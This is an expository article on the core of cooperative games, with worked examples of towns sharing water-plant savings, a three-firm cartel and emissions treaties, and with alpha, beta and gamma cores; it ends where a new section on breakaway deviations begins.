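# Coalitional stability and the core of a cooperative game: definition, the problem of checking every coalition, and the history from Edgeworth's contract curve

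## Players, coalitions and what a group can secure by itself

An agreement among several parties is coalitionally stable when no group of them could leave, act on its own and make every member of the group better off. Game theorists call the set of all such agreements the core. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described the idea in 1881 under another name, and game theorists rediscovered it in the 1950s. Economists have since used it to study markets, voting and the sharing of joint costs.

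The core is a concept from cooperative game theory. Players in a cooperative game may be as selfish as anyone else, but they can make binding agreements. A group can sign a contract that a court or some other authority will enforce. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, based his theory on "the absence of coalitions", in which each participant acts alone and does not communicate or collaborate with the others. In a cooperative game, on Nash's definition, the players can communicate and form coalitions, which an umpire enforces.

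The two branches also differ in how much detail they keep. Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that the fullest description of a game is a tree of moves, which shows who acts when and what each player knows at that moment. Removing the timing and the information leaves a table of strategies, with a payoff to each player for every combination. Removing the strategies as well leaves only a statement of what each group of players can get. Cooperative theory usually starts from this last description. This omits a great deal, but Serrano's reason is fair. Predictions from the detailed models can be highly sensitive to the details, so it is worth knowing which conclusions hold without them.

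### Coalitions and their worth

Suppose three towns, numbered 1, 2 and 3, each need a water plant. Each could build its own, two of them could share one, or all three could. A shared plant costs less than separate ones, so any group that shares one saves money.

| Towns sharing a plant | Total saving |
|---|---|
| Any one town, alone | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 80 |
| 1 and 3 | 60 |
| 2 and 3 | 40 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100 |

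The towns are the players. A coalition is any nonempty group of players, including a single town. The group of all n players is the grand coalition, written N. There are 2^n − 1 coalitions, because each player is either in or out and the empty group does not count. Three towns can therefore form seven coalitions. The number grows quickly with n. IIASA's *A Practical Introduction to Cooperative Game Theory* (1981) describes a water project among 18 municipalities in southern Sweden, which could form 262,143 coalitions. The researchers thought it impractical to work out a cost for each, so they first merged the municipalities into six blocks.

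The right-hand column of the table is the game's characteristic function, v, which assigns to each coalition S the total payoff v(S) that S can secure by its own efforts. For example, v(12) = 80 means that towns 1 and 2 can save 80 between them whatever town 3 does. This definition assumes, as Serrano makes explicit, that the players outside S cannot prevent S from getting v(S). The assumption seems harmless for towns with their own sources of water, but it is much less so for rival firms, whose profits depend on how much the others sell.

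The savings in the table are invented, but engineers and planners can calculate such numbers from costs. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, work through a hypothetical case very close to this one. Their municipalities A, B and C would pay 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 million dollars a year for separate facilities, or 12.2 million altogether. One facility for all three costs 10.6 million, so the grand coalition saves 1.6 million. In general, if c(S) is the cheapest way of serving the members of S without anybody else, then

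v(S) = (sum of c(i) over the members i of S) − c(S).

A and B would spend 10.7 million building separately and 10.3 million building together, so v(AB) = 0.4 million. B and C would also save 0.4 million. A and C would save nothing, because B lies between them and one shared plant would cost more than two separate ones.

That last case shows why savings games of this kind are superadditive. A game is superadditive when two separate coalitions lose nothing in total by merging:

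v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T), whenever S and T have no member in common.

If a merged coalition is free to carry on exactly as its two parts did, it should do at least as well as they did separately. The three-town game has this property, called superadditivity. For instance, adding town 3 to towns 1 and 2 raises the saving from 80 to 100. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, thinks superadditivity is a good assumption in many cases but names matching models as a possible exception. In the models Ray has in mind, people of different abilities form teams, and a team's output depends on its size as well as on who is in it, so a team of four may produce less than two pairs would.

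### When a payoff can change hands

Describing a coalition by one number makes sense only if its members can divide that amount as they please. Economists call this assumption transferable utility. For example, if two neighbours would each pay 20 to take a taxi home alone, and one taxi will take them both for 30, they save 10 by sharing. They can split that saving in any way, including giving all of it to one of them, by adjusting who pays what.

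Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, separate two assumptions that this example runs together. One concerns the rules: the players may make side payments, meaning transfers of money on top of whatever else they agree. The other concerns what the players want. Each player's utility must take the form

U(x, m) = u(x) + m,

where x is the outcome (a ride home, a water plant) and m is the money the player gains or loses. Under this formula an extra unit of money is worth the same to a player whatever the outcome, and the amount a player would pay to get one outcome instead of another does not depend on how rich the player is. That is roughly right when the sums at stake are small compared with people's incomes, and can be badly wrong when they are large.

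The name "transferable utility" has caused some confusion, because what players transfer is money, not satisfaction. Kaneko and Wooders interpret v(S) as describing only which lists of payoffs a coalition can reach. It does not imply that a unit of money does as much good to one player as to another. On their reading, comparisons between people's welfare come in, if at all, with some of the methods for choosing among those lists.

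Three housemates might vote on how to spend an evening together, with the majority deciding for everyone. In Kaneko and Wooders's figures for such a vote, voters 1 and 2 each get 10 from the first option and nothing from the second, while voter 3 gets nothing from the first and 15 from the second. If the housemates can pay each other for votes, the best total is 20, and they can divide it in any way. For example, they could choose the first option and have voters 1 and 2 each pay 5 to voter 3, which leaves them with 5, 5 and 10. Without payments, only two results are possible: 10, 10 and 0, or 0, 0 and 15. The utilities and the voting rule are unchanged, but a coalition can no longer divide its total freely among its members.

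In a game with non-transferable utility, each coalition S has a set V(S) instead of a number v(S). The set contains every list of payoffs that the members of S can secure for themselves. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, worked out how to make this change while keeping the structure of the older theory. Superadditivity carries over almost unchanged. It still means that two coalitions with no members in common can achieve together whatever they can achieve separately. The version with a single number is the special case in which V(S) contains all lists of payoffs that add up to v(S) or less.

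Nash objected to building transferable utility into the theory. He argued that if players in a particular situation can pay one another, the theorist can include those payments among the moves of the game, without assuming that every coalition in every game can make them. Theorists still describe what a coalition can secure with a single number mainly because this is much easier to work with.

### An exchange economy

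Much of the theory of the core is about trade, and the standard setting is an exchange economy. Production has already happened, and each person owns a fixed stock of goods, called an endowment. Each person also has preferences, a ranking of all the bundles of goods they might end up with. An allocation assigns each person a bundle, and it is feasible if the bundles together contain no more of any good than there is.

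Suppose Ann owns ten loaves of bread and Ben owns ten cheeses, and each ranks bundles by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of cheeses, so bread without cheese is worth nothing to either. Alone, each scores 0. If they trade five loaves for five cheeses, both score 25. If Ann instead ends up with nine of each good, she scores 81 and Ben scores 1. These scores only record each person's ranking, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well, so there is no point in adding Ann's score to Ben's. What the two can achieve together is therefore a set of pairs of scores, as in the housemates' vote.

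Some trades leave room for improvement. If Ann held six loaves and two cheeses (a score of 12) and Ben held the rest (32), Ann could give Ben two more loaves for two more cheeses, and their scores would rise to 16 and 36. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This does not require equal shares. Five of each good for both people is Pareto efficient, and so is nine of each for Ann and one of each for Ben.

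With more traders, a coalition can arrange any allocation among its members that uses no more than their combined endowments. The coalition needs nothing from outsiders, so an exchange economy avoids most of the difficulty about what the other players might do. If the economy also contains money, which everyone has plenty of and values as in the formula above, Kaneko and Wooders can again assign each coalition a single number, v(S), the largest total value that the members of S can obtain by redistributing their goods among themselves.

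Economists more often study such an economy through prices. A competitive equilibrium is a list of prices together with an allocation in which everyone gets the bundle they like best among those they can afford by selling their endowment, and total demand for each good equals its supply. Everyone believes that nothing they do will change the prices. In the example, a loaf and a cheese must have the same price. Ann then sells five loaves to buy five cheeses, Ben does the reverse, and nothing is left over. If a cheese cost twice as much as a loaf, Ann would want to keep five loaves and Ben, now richer, would want ten, but there are only ten loaves in total.

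This definition does not involve coalitions. Nobody in the model sets the prices either, and Serrano regards this as a real gap, because saying that supply and demand determine them comes close to repeating the definition.

### Dividing the hundred

The three towns do best by building one plant together, which saves 100, and they can divide this saving however they like. Their shares are x₁, x₂ and x₃. The shares should add up to 100, since otherwise the towns are wasting money that could make all of them better off. No town should get less than it could get alone, which here is 0. A division that meets both conditions is called an imputation. For any number of players, an imputation is a list of shares that adds up to v(N) and gives each player i at least v({i}).

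The second condition can rule out proposals that look reasonable. Young and colleagues try dividing the 10.6 million cost of a joint facility by population, a common method that is easy to explain. Municipality A would pay about 7.07 million, though it could supply itself for 6.5 million. If the cost were divided by water use, A would pay even more, 7.42 million.

For the three towns, though, the two conditions exclude very little. They allow town 1 to take the whole 100, or town 3 to take it. An equal split of 33⅓ each also meets both conditions, since a town alone saves nothing and no other division is better for all three. But this split gives towns 1 and 2 only 66⅔ between them, and a plant for just the two of them would save 80. They could leave town 3 out, take 40 each, and both be better off.

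Checking each town alone and all three together would not reveal this. The same thing can happen with costs. Suppose A, B and C agree to pay 6.4, 4.1 and 0.1 million. Each pays less than it would alone, and the payments exactly cover the joint facility. But A and B together pay 10.5 million for water they could supply themselves for 10.3 million, and Young and colleagues warn that such a pair may well back out if cooperation is voluntary. In larger games, the dissatisfied group can be larger too. Young and colleagues also describe a project in which seven users save 63 together, while any five of them could save 48. An equal split gives each user 9, so five users get 45 and would do better by themselves.

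The term "group rationality" has more than one meaning. Aumann calls an outcome "group rational" if no other outcome would give more to every player, which tests only the grand coalition. Young and colleagues use "group rationality" for the much stronger requirement that no group should pay more than it would on its own. The difference hardly matters with two players, because there are no groups between the individual and the whole, but with three players there are also three pairs to satisfy.

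When the towns divide the 100, towns 1 and 2 will want at least 80 between them, towns 1 and 3 at least 60, and towns 2 and 3 at least 40.

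## When a coalition can block an outcome

Some divisions meet all three of these demands. To find them, it helps to define exactly when a group can reject a proposal. A coalition S blocks a proposed outcome for everybody, such as a division of the 100, if its members could act alone and secure a result that leaves every one of them better off than the proposal would. Some writers say that S "improves upon" the proposal, or that S deviates.

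For S to block an outcome, everyone in S must agree that the alternative is better, as Hart writes in *Classical Cooperative Theory I*, so a majority within S is not enough. The players outside S have no say. If towns 1 and 2 reject the equal split and build a plant for two, town 3 cannot stop them, even though it loses its 33⅓.

With transferable utility, S can block x exactly when v(S) is greater than x(S), the sum of the shares its members receive under x. If v(S) is greater, the members can leave, give each member their old share and divide the remainder equally, so everyone in S gains. Otherwise, no division of v(S) can give every member more than before. For towns 1 and 2 under the equal split, the difference is 13⅓, so each town could gain 6⅔.

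Game theorists call this difference, v(S) − x(S), the excess of S. Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, describes it as what the coalition would gain by withdrawing to act alone, or lose if the number is negative. Hart calls it the coalition's "complaint". A coalition can block when its excess is positive, but not when it is zero, because its members would then have the same total to share after leaving and could not all gain.

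The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition can block. With transferable utility, it contains every division x for which

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The first condition is an equation because the grand coalition would block any outcome that distributes less than v(N). The second condition also applies to single players, so every core outcome is an imputation.

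### Solving the three-town game

The three towns share exactly 100, so if towns 1 and 2 must together get at least 80, town 3 can get at most 20. In the same way, town 2 can get at most 40 and town 1 at most 60. Each limit equals the savings that town adds when it joins the other two. For example, towns 1 and 2 save 80 without town 3 and 100 with it.

The three limits add up to 120, which is 20 too much. If town 3 gives up the whole 20, the division is (60, 40, 0). If town 2 gives it up, the division is (60, 20, 20), and if town 1 does, it is (40, 40, 20). The core is the triangle with these three corners, including its edges. A division such as (50, 35, 15) lies inside it. The table shows each pair's excess under four divisions.

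| Division | Towns 1 and 2 | Towns 1 and 3 | Towns 2 and 3 | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓) | 13⅓ | −6⅔ | −26⅔ | No |
| (100, 0, 0) | −20 | −40 | 40 | No |
| (60, 40, 0) | −20 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (50, 35, 15) | −5 | −5 | −10 | Yes |

The imputations also form a triangle, and at each corner one town takes everything. The core covers 4% of the triangle's area. In the rest of the triangle, at least one pair of towns can block the division, although no single town can and neither can all three together.

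### Votes and goods

Without transferable utility there is no single total to compare, so the test again checks each member's payoff. An outcome x in V(N) is in the core if no coalition S has a list of payoffs y in V(S) with yᵢ > xᵢ for every member i of S.

In the housemates' vote, voters 1 and 2 each get 10 from the first option, and voter 3 gets 15 from the second. If they cannot pay each other, the first option is the only core outcome. Voters 1 and 2 would block the second option, and neither would gain by joining voter 3 to block the first. If payments are allowed and preferences stay the same, voter 3 can offer either of them up to 15 to support the second option. To prevent both deals, voters 1 and 2 would need at least 15 each, but the best total available is 20, so no outcome is in the core.

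In an exchange economy, a coalition blocks an allocation if it can redistribute its members' endowments so that each member gets a bundle they prefer. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, points out that this idea, unlike competitive equilibrium, makes sense even in a market of two or three people.

Ann and Ben each score 0 alone, so every Pareto efficient allocation between them is in the core. Suppose a third trader, Bea, arrives with another ten cheeses and the same preferences. If Ann and Ben still swap five loaves for five cheeses, they score 25 each and Bea scores 0. But if Ann instead trades four loaves for six of Bea's cheeses, Ann scores 36 and Bea, with four of each, scores 16. They both gain, so they block the allocation that leaves Bea out.

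### When only some members gain

In *Core of a replica economy*, Border (2006) says a coalition weakly blocks an outcome if it has an alternative that every member finds at least as good and at least one finds better. Game theorists call the set of outcomes that no coalition can weakly block the strict core, and they sometimes call the ordinary core the weak core to distinguish the two. Weak blocking is easier to achieve than ordinary blocking, so the strict core always lies inside the ordinary core.

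The difference between blocking and weak blocking disappears with transferable utility. If one member of S gains and none loses, then v(S) must be greater than x(S), and the gainer can share the surplus with the rest. The two also coincide in many exchange economies. Border gives a lemma showing this when everyone always wants more of every good and preferences are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a bundle cannot reverse a definite preference. The member who gains can then give the others a little of each good in their own bundle, which makes the others better off and still leaves the giver better off than before.

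The difference between blocking and weak blocking matters when members of a coalition cannot transfer gains to one another. Suppose three students, A, B and C, must split into a pair and one person working alone. B and C each want to work with A and would rather work alone than with each other. A is equally happy with either and dislikes working alone. If A works with B, then A and C can weakly block, since C would gain and A would be no worse off. If A works with C, then A and B can do the same. Both pairings are in the ordinary core, because A never gains by switching, but the strict core is empty.

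Games like this, in which people care only about who is in their group, are called hedonic games. Bhattacharya (2022), in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, mentions them when criticising a common technical assumption, "non-levelness", under which any weakly blocked outcome is also blocked outright. He argues that it reintroduces some transferability into a theory meant to do without it. The student example supports his argument, because A would have a reason to switch if C could pay A even a small sum.

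### Undominated imputations

Another way to define the core is to compare complete divisions. An imputation y dominates another, x, through a coalition S if every member of S gets more under y and the shares of S under y total no more than v(S). The core is the set of imputations that no other imputation dominates. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets, an older solution, also use this relation.

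Domination is usually equivalent to blocking, but the two can differ because y must be an imputation, so it must also give each player outside S at least what that player can get alone. Kikuta's *A property of the undominated core for TU games* gives an example where they differ. Three players can get 5 together and nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 can get 2, players 1 and 3 can get 3, and players 2 and 3 can get 6. The inequalities have no solution, since players 2 and 3 must receive at least 6 and there is only 5 to share. Yet no imputation dominates (0, 2, 3). Giving player 2 more than 2 and player 3 more than 3 would leave player 1 with less than 0, which an imputation cannot do because player 1 can get 0 alone. Neither of the other pairs can get more than it already has.

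The example is odd because players 2 and 3 do better without player 1, so the game is not superadditive. Tijs, Brânzei and colleagues (2002), in *On Cores and Stable Sets for Fuzzy Games*, state a condition under which the two definitions always agree:

v(N) ≥ v(S) + (sum of v({i}) over the players i outside S), for every coalition S.

This condition means that the grand coalition can get at least the total of what S gets by acting together and what each other player gets alone. Every superadditive game, including the three-town game, meets it. Tijs and colleagues also note that whenever the two sets differ, the set given by the inequalities is empty.

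Where they differ, the inequalities seem closer to the original idea. Players 2 and 3 in Kikuta's game can leave with 6, and it is hard to see why they should first need to find a division of 5 that player 1 would accept. Hart avoids the problem by letting any payoff list that S can reach dominate an imputation, even if that list is not part of an imputation.

### One division, many or none

With transferable utility, each condition x(S) ≥ v(S) allows every division on one side of a flat boundary and on the boundary itself. The core is where all these regions overlap, so it is closed (it includes its own edges) and convex (it includes every point on a straight line between any two of its members). For the towns, (60, 40, 0) and (40, 40, 20) are both in the core, so no coalition can block the division halfway between them, (50, 40, 10).

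Without transferable utility, averaging the scores from two core allocations may give a result that no allocation can achieve. For example, one core allocation between Ann and Ben gives them scores of 81 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 81. The average is 41 each, but no trade can give both of them more than 25.

Changing one number in the three-town game can greatly change the size of the core. Suppose towns 2 and 3 could save 60 together instead of 40. Town 1 could then have at most 40, and the three limits would be 40, 40 and 20. These add up to exactly 100, so (40, 40, 20) would be the only division in the core. If towns 2 and 3 could save even slightly more than 60, the core would be empty. If the plant needed all three towns, so that no pair could save anything, any town could veto the project, but every imputation would be in the core because no group could do better by leaving.

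### Stability and fairness

A stable division need not be fair. The best-known alternative to the core is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It gives each player the average amount that player adds to the value of the group already present, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. The three towns could arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Town 1 adds | Town 2 adds | Town 3 adds |
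|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 43⅓ | 33⅓ | 23⅓ |

This division gives towns 1 and 2 a total of 76⅔, so they can block it, as they can block the equal split. Town 3 gets more than the 20 it adds to the other two because the average also counts the 60 it would add to town 1 alone and the 40 to town 2 alone.

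Serrano treats the core mainly as a prediction of what players will agree on, and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation that those who contribute more should receive more. He concedes that this may be too simple, but Shapley's axioms support the distinction. They require that the shares add up to v(N), that players who contribute equally receive equal shares, that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing, and that the shares in the sum of two games equal the sum of the shares in each. Only the Shapley value meets all four axioms, none of which involves a group's power to leave.

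The division (60, 40, 0) is in the core, but it gives town 3 nothing, even though the project saves 20 more when town 3 joins. Town 3 can't insist on a share because it could save only 60 with town 1, which already gets 60, or 40 with town 2, which already gets 40.

Serrano computes the core and the Shapley value for a parliament of 100 seats in which a simple majority controls a prize worth 1. If one party has 90 seats, the core contains only the division that gives that party everything, and the Shapley value is the same. If the largest party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each, the core is empty. The Shapley value still exists, and gives a third of the prize to the largest party and two fifteenths to each of the others. This division reflects the parties' influence reasonably well, but it is unlikely to last as a deal, because some majority could always do better by breaking it.

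The Shapley value is always stable in a convex game, which is a game where a player never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one within it. *Axiomatic characterizations of the core without consistency* (Béal, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1971 theorem of Shapley's that in a convex game, every row of contributions like those in the table is in the core. Every weighted average of the rows is also in the core, and the Shapley value is one of those averages. The three-town game is not convex, because town 3 adds 60 to town 1 but only 20 to towns 1 and 2 together.

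### Choosing within the core

A common objection to the core is that it often fails to pick one outcome. Serrano describes it as usually a large set, containing outcomes that treat the players very differently. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026), a survey, gives this as a reason to study other solutions, along with the possibility that the core is empty. The objection has some force for the three towns, since Town 3 might get nothing or might get 20. It is much stronger for Ann and Ben alone, because their core runs from Ann having everything to Ben having everything.

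One response is to select a single point from the core. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. For the towns this gives (53⅓, 33⅓, 13⅓), where every pair receives 6⅔ more than it could save alone. Hart notes that the nucleolus is in the core whenever the core is not empty, and mentions its use in dividing the cost of airport runways among airlines. But choosing the nucleolus requires a further principle, that a group's complaint matters more when more money is at stake in it. Someone could accept the reasoning about blocking and still reject that principle. Town 3, for example, might prefer a division that gave it the full 20.

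One can also defend the lack of a single answer. Serrano describes a bargaining procedure by Perry and Reny in which anyone may speak at any moment. The first to speak proposes a coalition that includes the speaker and a division of what it can get. If all its members accept, they leave with their shares and the others carry on. Otherwise anyone can make a new proposal. Perry and Reny assume that both the whole game and the smaller game among any group of its players have a nonempty core. They also consider only strategies that do not depend on what happened earlier. The agreements that can result are then exactly the core outcomes. Any member of a blocking coalition would have reason to propose leaving, and the other members would have reason to accept.

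By contrast, a procedure with a fixed order of speaking would typically favour whoever spoke first, so it could not produce the whole core. This suggests that the choice among core outcomes depends on who can speak when, and on other details that the characteristic function leaves out. If so, we should not expect a theory that starts from that function to give a single answer. The core still sets useful limits for the towns, with town 1 getting between 40 and 60 and town 2 between 20 and 40.

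### Peleg's axioms

Bezalel Peleg, a mathematician, approached the core from the other direction in the 1980s. He listed properties that a rule for selecting outcomes might have, and proved that only the core has them all. Hart and Driessen both state his 1986 theorem for games with transferable utility and a nonempty core. It uses four properties:

- The rule always selects at least one outcome.
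- No player receives less than they could get alone.
- If the rule selects x in one game and y in another with the same players, it selects x + y in the game that adds the two together.
- The rule is consistent: if some players take their agreed shares and step aside, the rule still selects the remaining players' shares in the smaller game they are left with.

The division (50, 35, 15) illustrates consistency. If town 3 accepts its 15, towns 1 and 2 have 85 to divide. Either of them can still cooperate with town 3, as long as town 3 gets its 15. Town 1 could therefore get 60 − 15 = 45 without town 2, and town 2 could get 40 − 15 = 25 without town 1. The original shares of 50 and 35 exceed these amounts, so they are in the core of the smaller game too.

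These properties are reasonable, but they do not make a decisive case for the core. Adding two games together is mathematically convenient, but it is not obvious why negotiators should care about it. Consistency is easier to defend, but other solutions have it too. Hart reports a 1975 theorem by Sobolev that combines the same consistency requirement with different axioms, including that the rule must select exactly one outcome. Only a close relative of the nucleolus satisfies all of them. A person who insists on a single outcome can therefore accept consistency and still reject the core.

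Bhattacharya, who offers new axioms, says that the core has an immediate intuitive explanation, while some other solutions rely more on axioms for their appeal. Serrano notes that axioms for the core came much later than the concept. The case for the core rests mostly on the definition of blocking. If a group can make all its members better off by leaving, and nothing prevents it from organising, there is little reason to expect it to stay.

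## What a departing group can expect from everyone else

Town 3 cannot change what towns 1 and 2 would save by leaving, but rival firms do affect one another's profits. Suppose three firms can make a product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. As a cartel they would sell 6 units at a price of 6 and share a profit of 36, or 12 each if they split it equally. If one firm leaves and the other two keep coordinating, the leaver sells 4 units, the other two sell 4 between them, and the leaver earns 16. If the other two start competing as well, each firm sells 3 units and earns 9. If the other two flood the market with 12 units, the price falls to zero and the leaver earns nothing. Whether a firm should leave therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

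Economists call effects like these externalities. Where they exist, v(S) depends on how the players outside S behave. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) starts from the partition function, which gives a coalition a separate worth for each way the outsiders might group themselves. Ten outsiders can do so in 115,975 ways. To give each coalition a single worth, and so define a core, a theorist has to assume how the outsiders will respond. The test for blocking is unchanged, but different assumptions can give different cores.

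### Outsiders who do their worst

The oldest assumption is that a departing group counts only on payoffs that outsiders cannot prevent. Aumann defined this in two ways. A coalition is alpha-effective for a list of payoffs if it could commit first to a joint strategy that gives every member at least the listed amount whatever the outsiders do. It is beta-effective if it could always secure at least those amounts by choosing its strategy after seeing what the outsiders chose.

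Aumann's example of the difference between alpha- and beta-effectiveness has two partners facing one outsider. The partners jointly choose top or bottom, and the outsider chooses left or right. Top and left gives the first partner 1 and the second −1. Bottom and right gives the first −1 and the second 1. The other two combinations give both partners 0. If the partners move second, they can always get 0 each by answering left with bottom and right with top. If they move first, the outsider can make one of them lose. Even if they choose at random, the outsider can still give one of them an expected loss. So the partners are beta-effective for (0, 0) but not alpha-effective.

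Under beta, a coalition moves second, which can only help it, so it can block at least as many outcomes as under alpha. The beta core therefore lies inside the alpha core. With transferable utility the two cores coincide if coalitions can randomise over their joint strategies. The partners' payoffs always sum to 0, so whichever partner gained could compensate the other.

Outsiders need a reason to do their worst if it also hurts them. Aumann's explanation was that the game is repeated, so a group that could gain now may hold back for fear of later retaliation. He showed that the payoffs in the beta core are exactly those that can last when the same players repeat the game forever and no coalition can profitably change its long-run strategy.

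This is much less convincing for a group that expects to leave once and for good. In *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, Chander and Tulkens (1997) ask why a departing group should expect outsiders to punish it by polluting as much as possible, when doing so may reduce the outsiders' own payoffs. Assuming such punishment can also make the core too large to be useful. Chander and Tulkens cite a model of acid rain by Karl-Göran Mäler in which countries can emit without limit, so no group can guarantee itself anything and every Pareto efficient outcome is in the core.

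### A treaty among three countries

Suppose three identical countries are deciding how much to cut their emissions. Each unit of cuts, wherever it happens, is worth 2 to every country, and a country that cuts q units pays q². A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than 2 per unit. If none of them cooperate, they cut 3 units in total and each gets 6 − 1 = 5. Two countries acting together count the benefit to both, so each cuts 2 units. If all three act together, each cuts 3 units and gets 18 − 9 = 9, for a total of 27. The countries can pay one another, so a treaty among all three can divide the 27 in any way.

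The table shows what one country or a pair could get by leaving the treaty, under four assumptions about what the other countries would do. It then shows whether three versions of the treaty would be stable. In every version each country cuts 3 units, and only the payments differ.

| What the others do | One country gets | A pair gets | (12, 12, 3) | (10, 10, 7) | (9, 9, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
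| Cut nothing | 1 | 8 | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Split up and each do what suits it | 5 | 12 | Blocked | Stable | Stable |
| Stay together and do what suits them both | 9 | 12 | Blocked | Blocked | Stable |
| Keep cutting 3 units each | 13 | 20 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The worst the others can do to a departing group is cut nothing, so the first row gives the alpha core and, in this example, the beta core too. This punishment hurts the outsiders too, because an outsider that cuts nothing instead of 1 unit saves 1 but loses a benefit of 2.

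*Testing Core Membership in Public Goods Economies* (Bodwin, 2017) is mainly about an algorithm for testing stability, but its definition of a deviation includes the first row's assumption. A public good is one that everyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a park or clean air. In Bodwin's model, each person chooses how much to contribute, and everyone benefits. A coalition has a deviation if all its members prefer some outcome in which outsiders contribute nothing. This is the worst outsiders can do to the coalition, but they need not be acting out of spite. If a park is worth less to each person than the effort of working on it, outsiders would contribute nothing anyway. In the treaty, by contrast, each country would want to cut 1 unit even if it had no partners.

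Chander and Tulkens prefer the assumption in the second row. When S leaves, its members jointly choose their best reply to the other players' actions, and each remaining player separately chooses its own best reply. The total that S receives is its gamma worth, and the resulting core is the gamma core. A coalition never does worse under this assumption than under alpha, so the gamma core lies inside the alpha core. In the treaty, the gamma core excludes (12, 12, 3) because country 3 would get 5 without any agreement.

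In the last row, the other countries keep making the same cuts after a group leaves. No treaty in the example is stable under this assumption, and Chander and Tulkens prove that none can be in their general model. A stable treaty would have to be efficient and leave no single country wanting to change its own emissions, but in their model a country acting alone always pollutes too much. They reject the assumption because the others would have no reason to keep making those cuts once the agreement had broken down.

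### Chander and Tulkens's division

Chander and Tulkens also give a division that is in the gamma core. Let bᵢ be the value to country i of one more unit of cuts, and b(N) the sum of these values over all countries. Each country bears

its cost without a treaty + (bᵢ / b(N)) × (the extra cost of the efficient cuts),

where the extra cost is the total for all countries, over and above what they would have spent without a treaty.

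Suppose the countries differ, so that each unit cut is worth 2 to countries 1 and 2 but 8 to country 3, with the same costs as before. Without a treaty they cut 1, 1 and 4 units, spend 18 in total and end up with 11, 11 and 32. Under the efficient treaty, they cut 6 units each at a cost of 36 each. Without payments, countries 1 and 2 would each gain 36 and spend 36, leaving them with 0 instead of the 11 they get without a treaty. The treaty's extra cost is 108 − 18 = 90. Countries 1 and 2 each bear a sixth of this and country 3 bears two thirds, so country 3 pays 20 to each of the others. The payoffs are then 20, 20 and 68, and no country or pair could do better by leaving if the others split up.

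Chander and Tulkens prove that this works for any number of countries when the value of a unit of cuts is constant, as it is here. They extend the result to cases where that value does not fall too much as the environment gets cleaner, and to countries with identical preferences. In *The w-value*, Fan and Wang (2025) derive another division in the gamma core, using an initial allocation of emission permits together with taxes and subsidies that balance. They argue that governments need such rules because the gamma core by itself does not determine which policy to adopt.

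### Would the others really split up?

In the treaty example, countries 1 and 2 might not split up if country 3 leaves, because they get 6 each by staying together and only 5 each by splitting up. Country 3 could therefore expect 9 rather than 5, and would leave any treaty that gave it less than 9. The same is true of the other two countries, so only the equal division would survive. With four such countries, no division would survive, because an efficient treaty gives them 64 in total, or 16 each on average, but a country that leaves gets 19 if the other three stay together.

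By contrast, once one firm leaves the cartel, the other two would earn 8 each by coordinating and 9 each by competing, so they would probably split up, as Chander and Tulkens assume. The recursive core applies this kind of reasoning to games in general. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trace it to Huang and Sjöström in 2003 and Kóczy in 2007. The departing group works out what the outsiders would agree on by treating their situation as a smaller game of the same kind. This is harder than applying one assumption everywhere, but the two examples suggest that the outsiders' response depends on the case.

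Chander and Tulkens knew that the outsiders might stay together. They note that a departing coalition generally does better if the outsiders form larger groups, so their assumption is mildly pessimistic. In *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (2003), Chander defends it by supposing that coalitions can merge and break up freely and care only about where they end up. On that view, countries 1 and 2 might accept 5 each for a while to bring country 3 back into a treaty worth 9 to each of them. That seems possible, but they would have to be confident that country 3 would return.

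Much of the literature on environmental treaties assumes that the remaining signatories stay together when one leaves. It considers only moves by single countries, as Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. A treaty is internally stable if no signatory would gain by leaving and externally stable if no other country would gain by joining. In the four-country example, a treaty among three countries is stable in both senses. Each signatory gets 11 and would still get 11 after leaving, while the outsider gets 19 and would get 16 by joining. This fits the literature's usual finding that only two or three countries sign. The outsider is free riding, benefiting from the others' cuts without sharing the cost.

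Optimistic and pessimistic models of treaties disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what happens after a country leaves. Grabisch and colleagues point out that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States from the Paris Agreement. Neither withdrawal ended the treaty, which is evidence against assuming that every departure destroys the whole agreement, though the remaining members' obligations were also much looser than those in the models.

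A group may not know what the others will do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let it assign probabilities to the possible groupings and compare its expected payoff with its current one. In the cartel, if p is the probability that the other two firms keep coordinating, a firm that leaves expects 9 + 7p, which beats an equal share of 12 only if p is greater than 3/7. Their main result gives conditions under which equal division is stable for any number of players, in games where all players are alike and a coalition gains when outsiders merge. Roughly, groups must think it less likely that outsiders will form a few large coalitions as the number of outsiders grows. They justify this condition by arguing that more people are harder to coordinate. The beliefs need not be correct, so an agreement could be stable only because its members underestimate how likely the others are to coordinate.

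### Deviations that would themselves break up

So far we have assumed that the members of a departing group stay together. But if some of them could do better by leaving that group in turn, the first departure might never happen, and perhaps it should not count against the original proposal.

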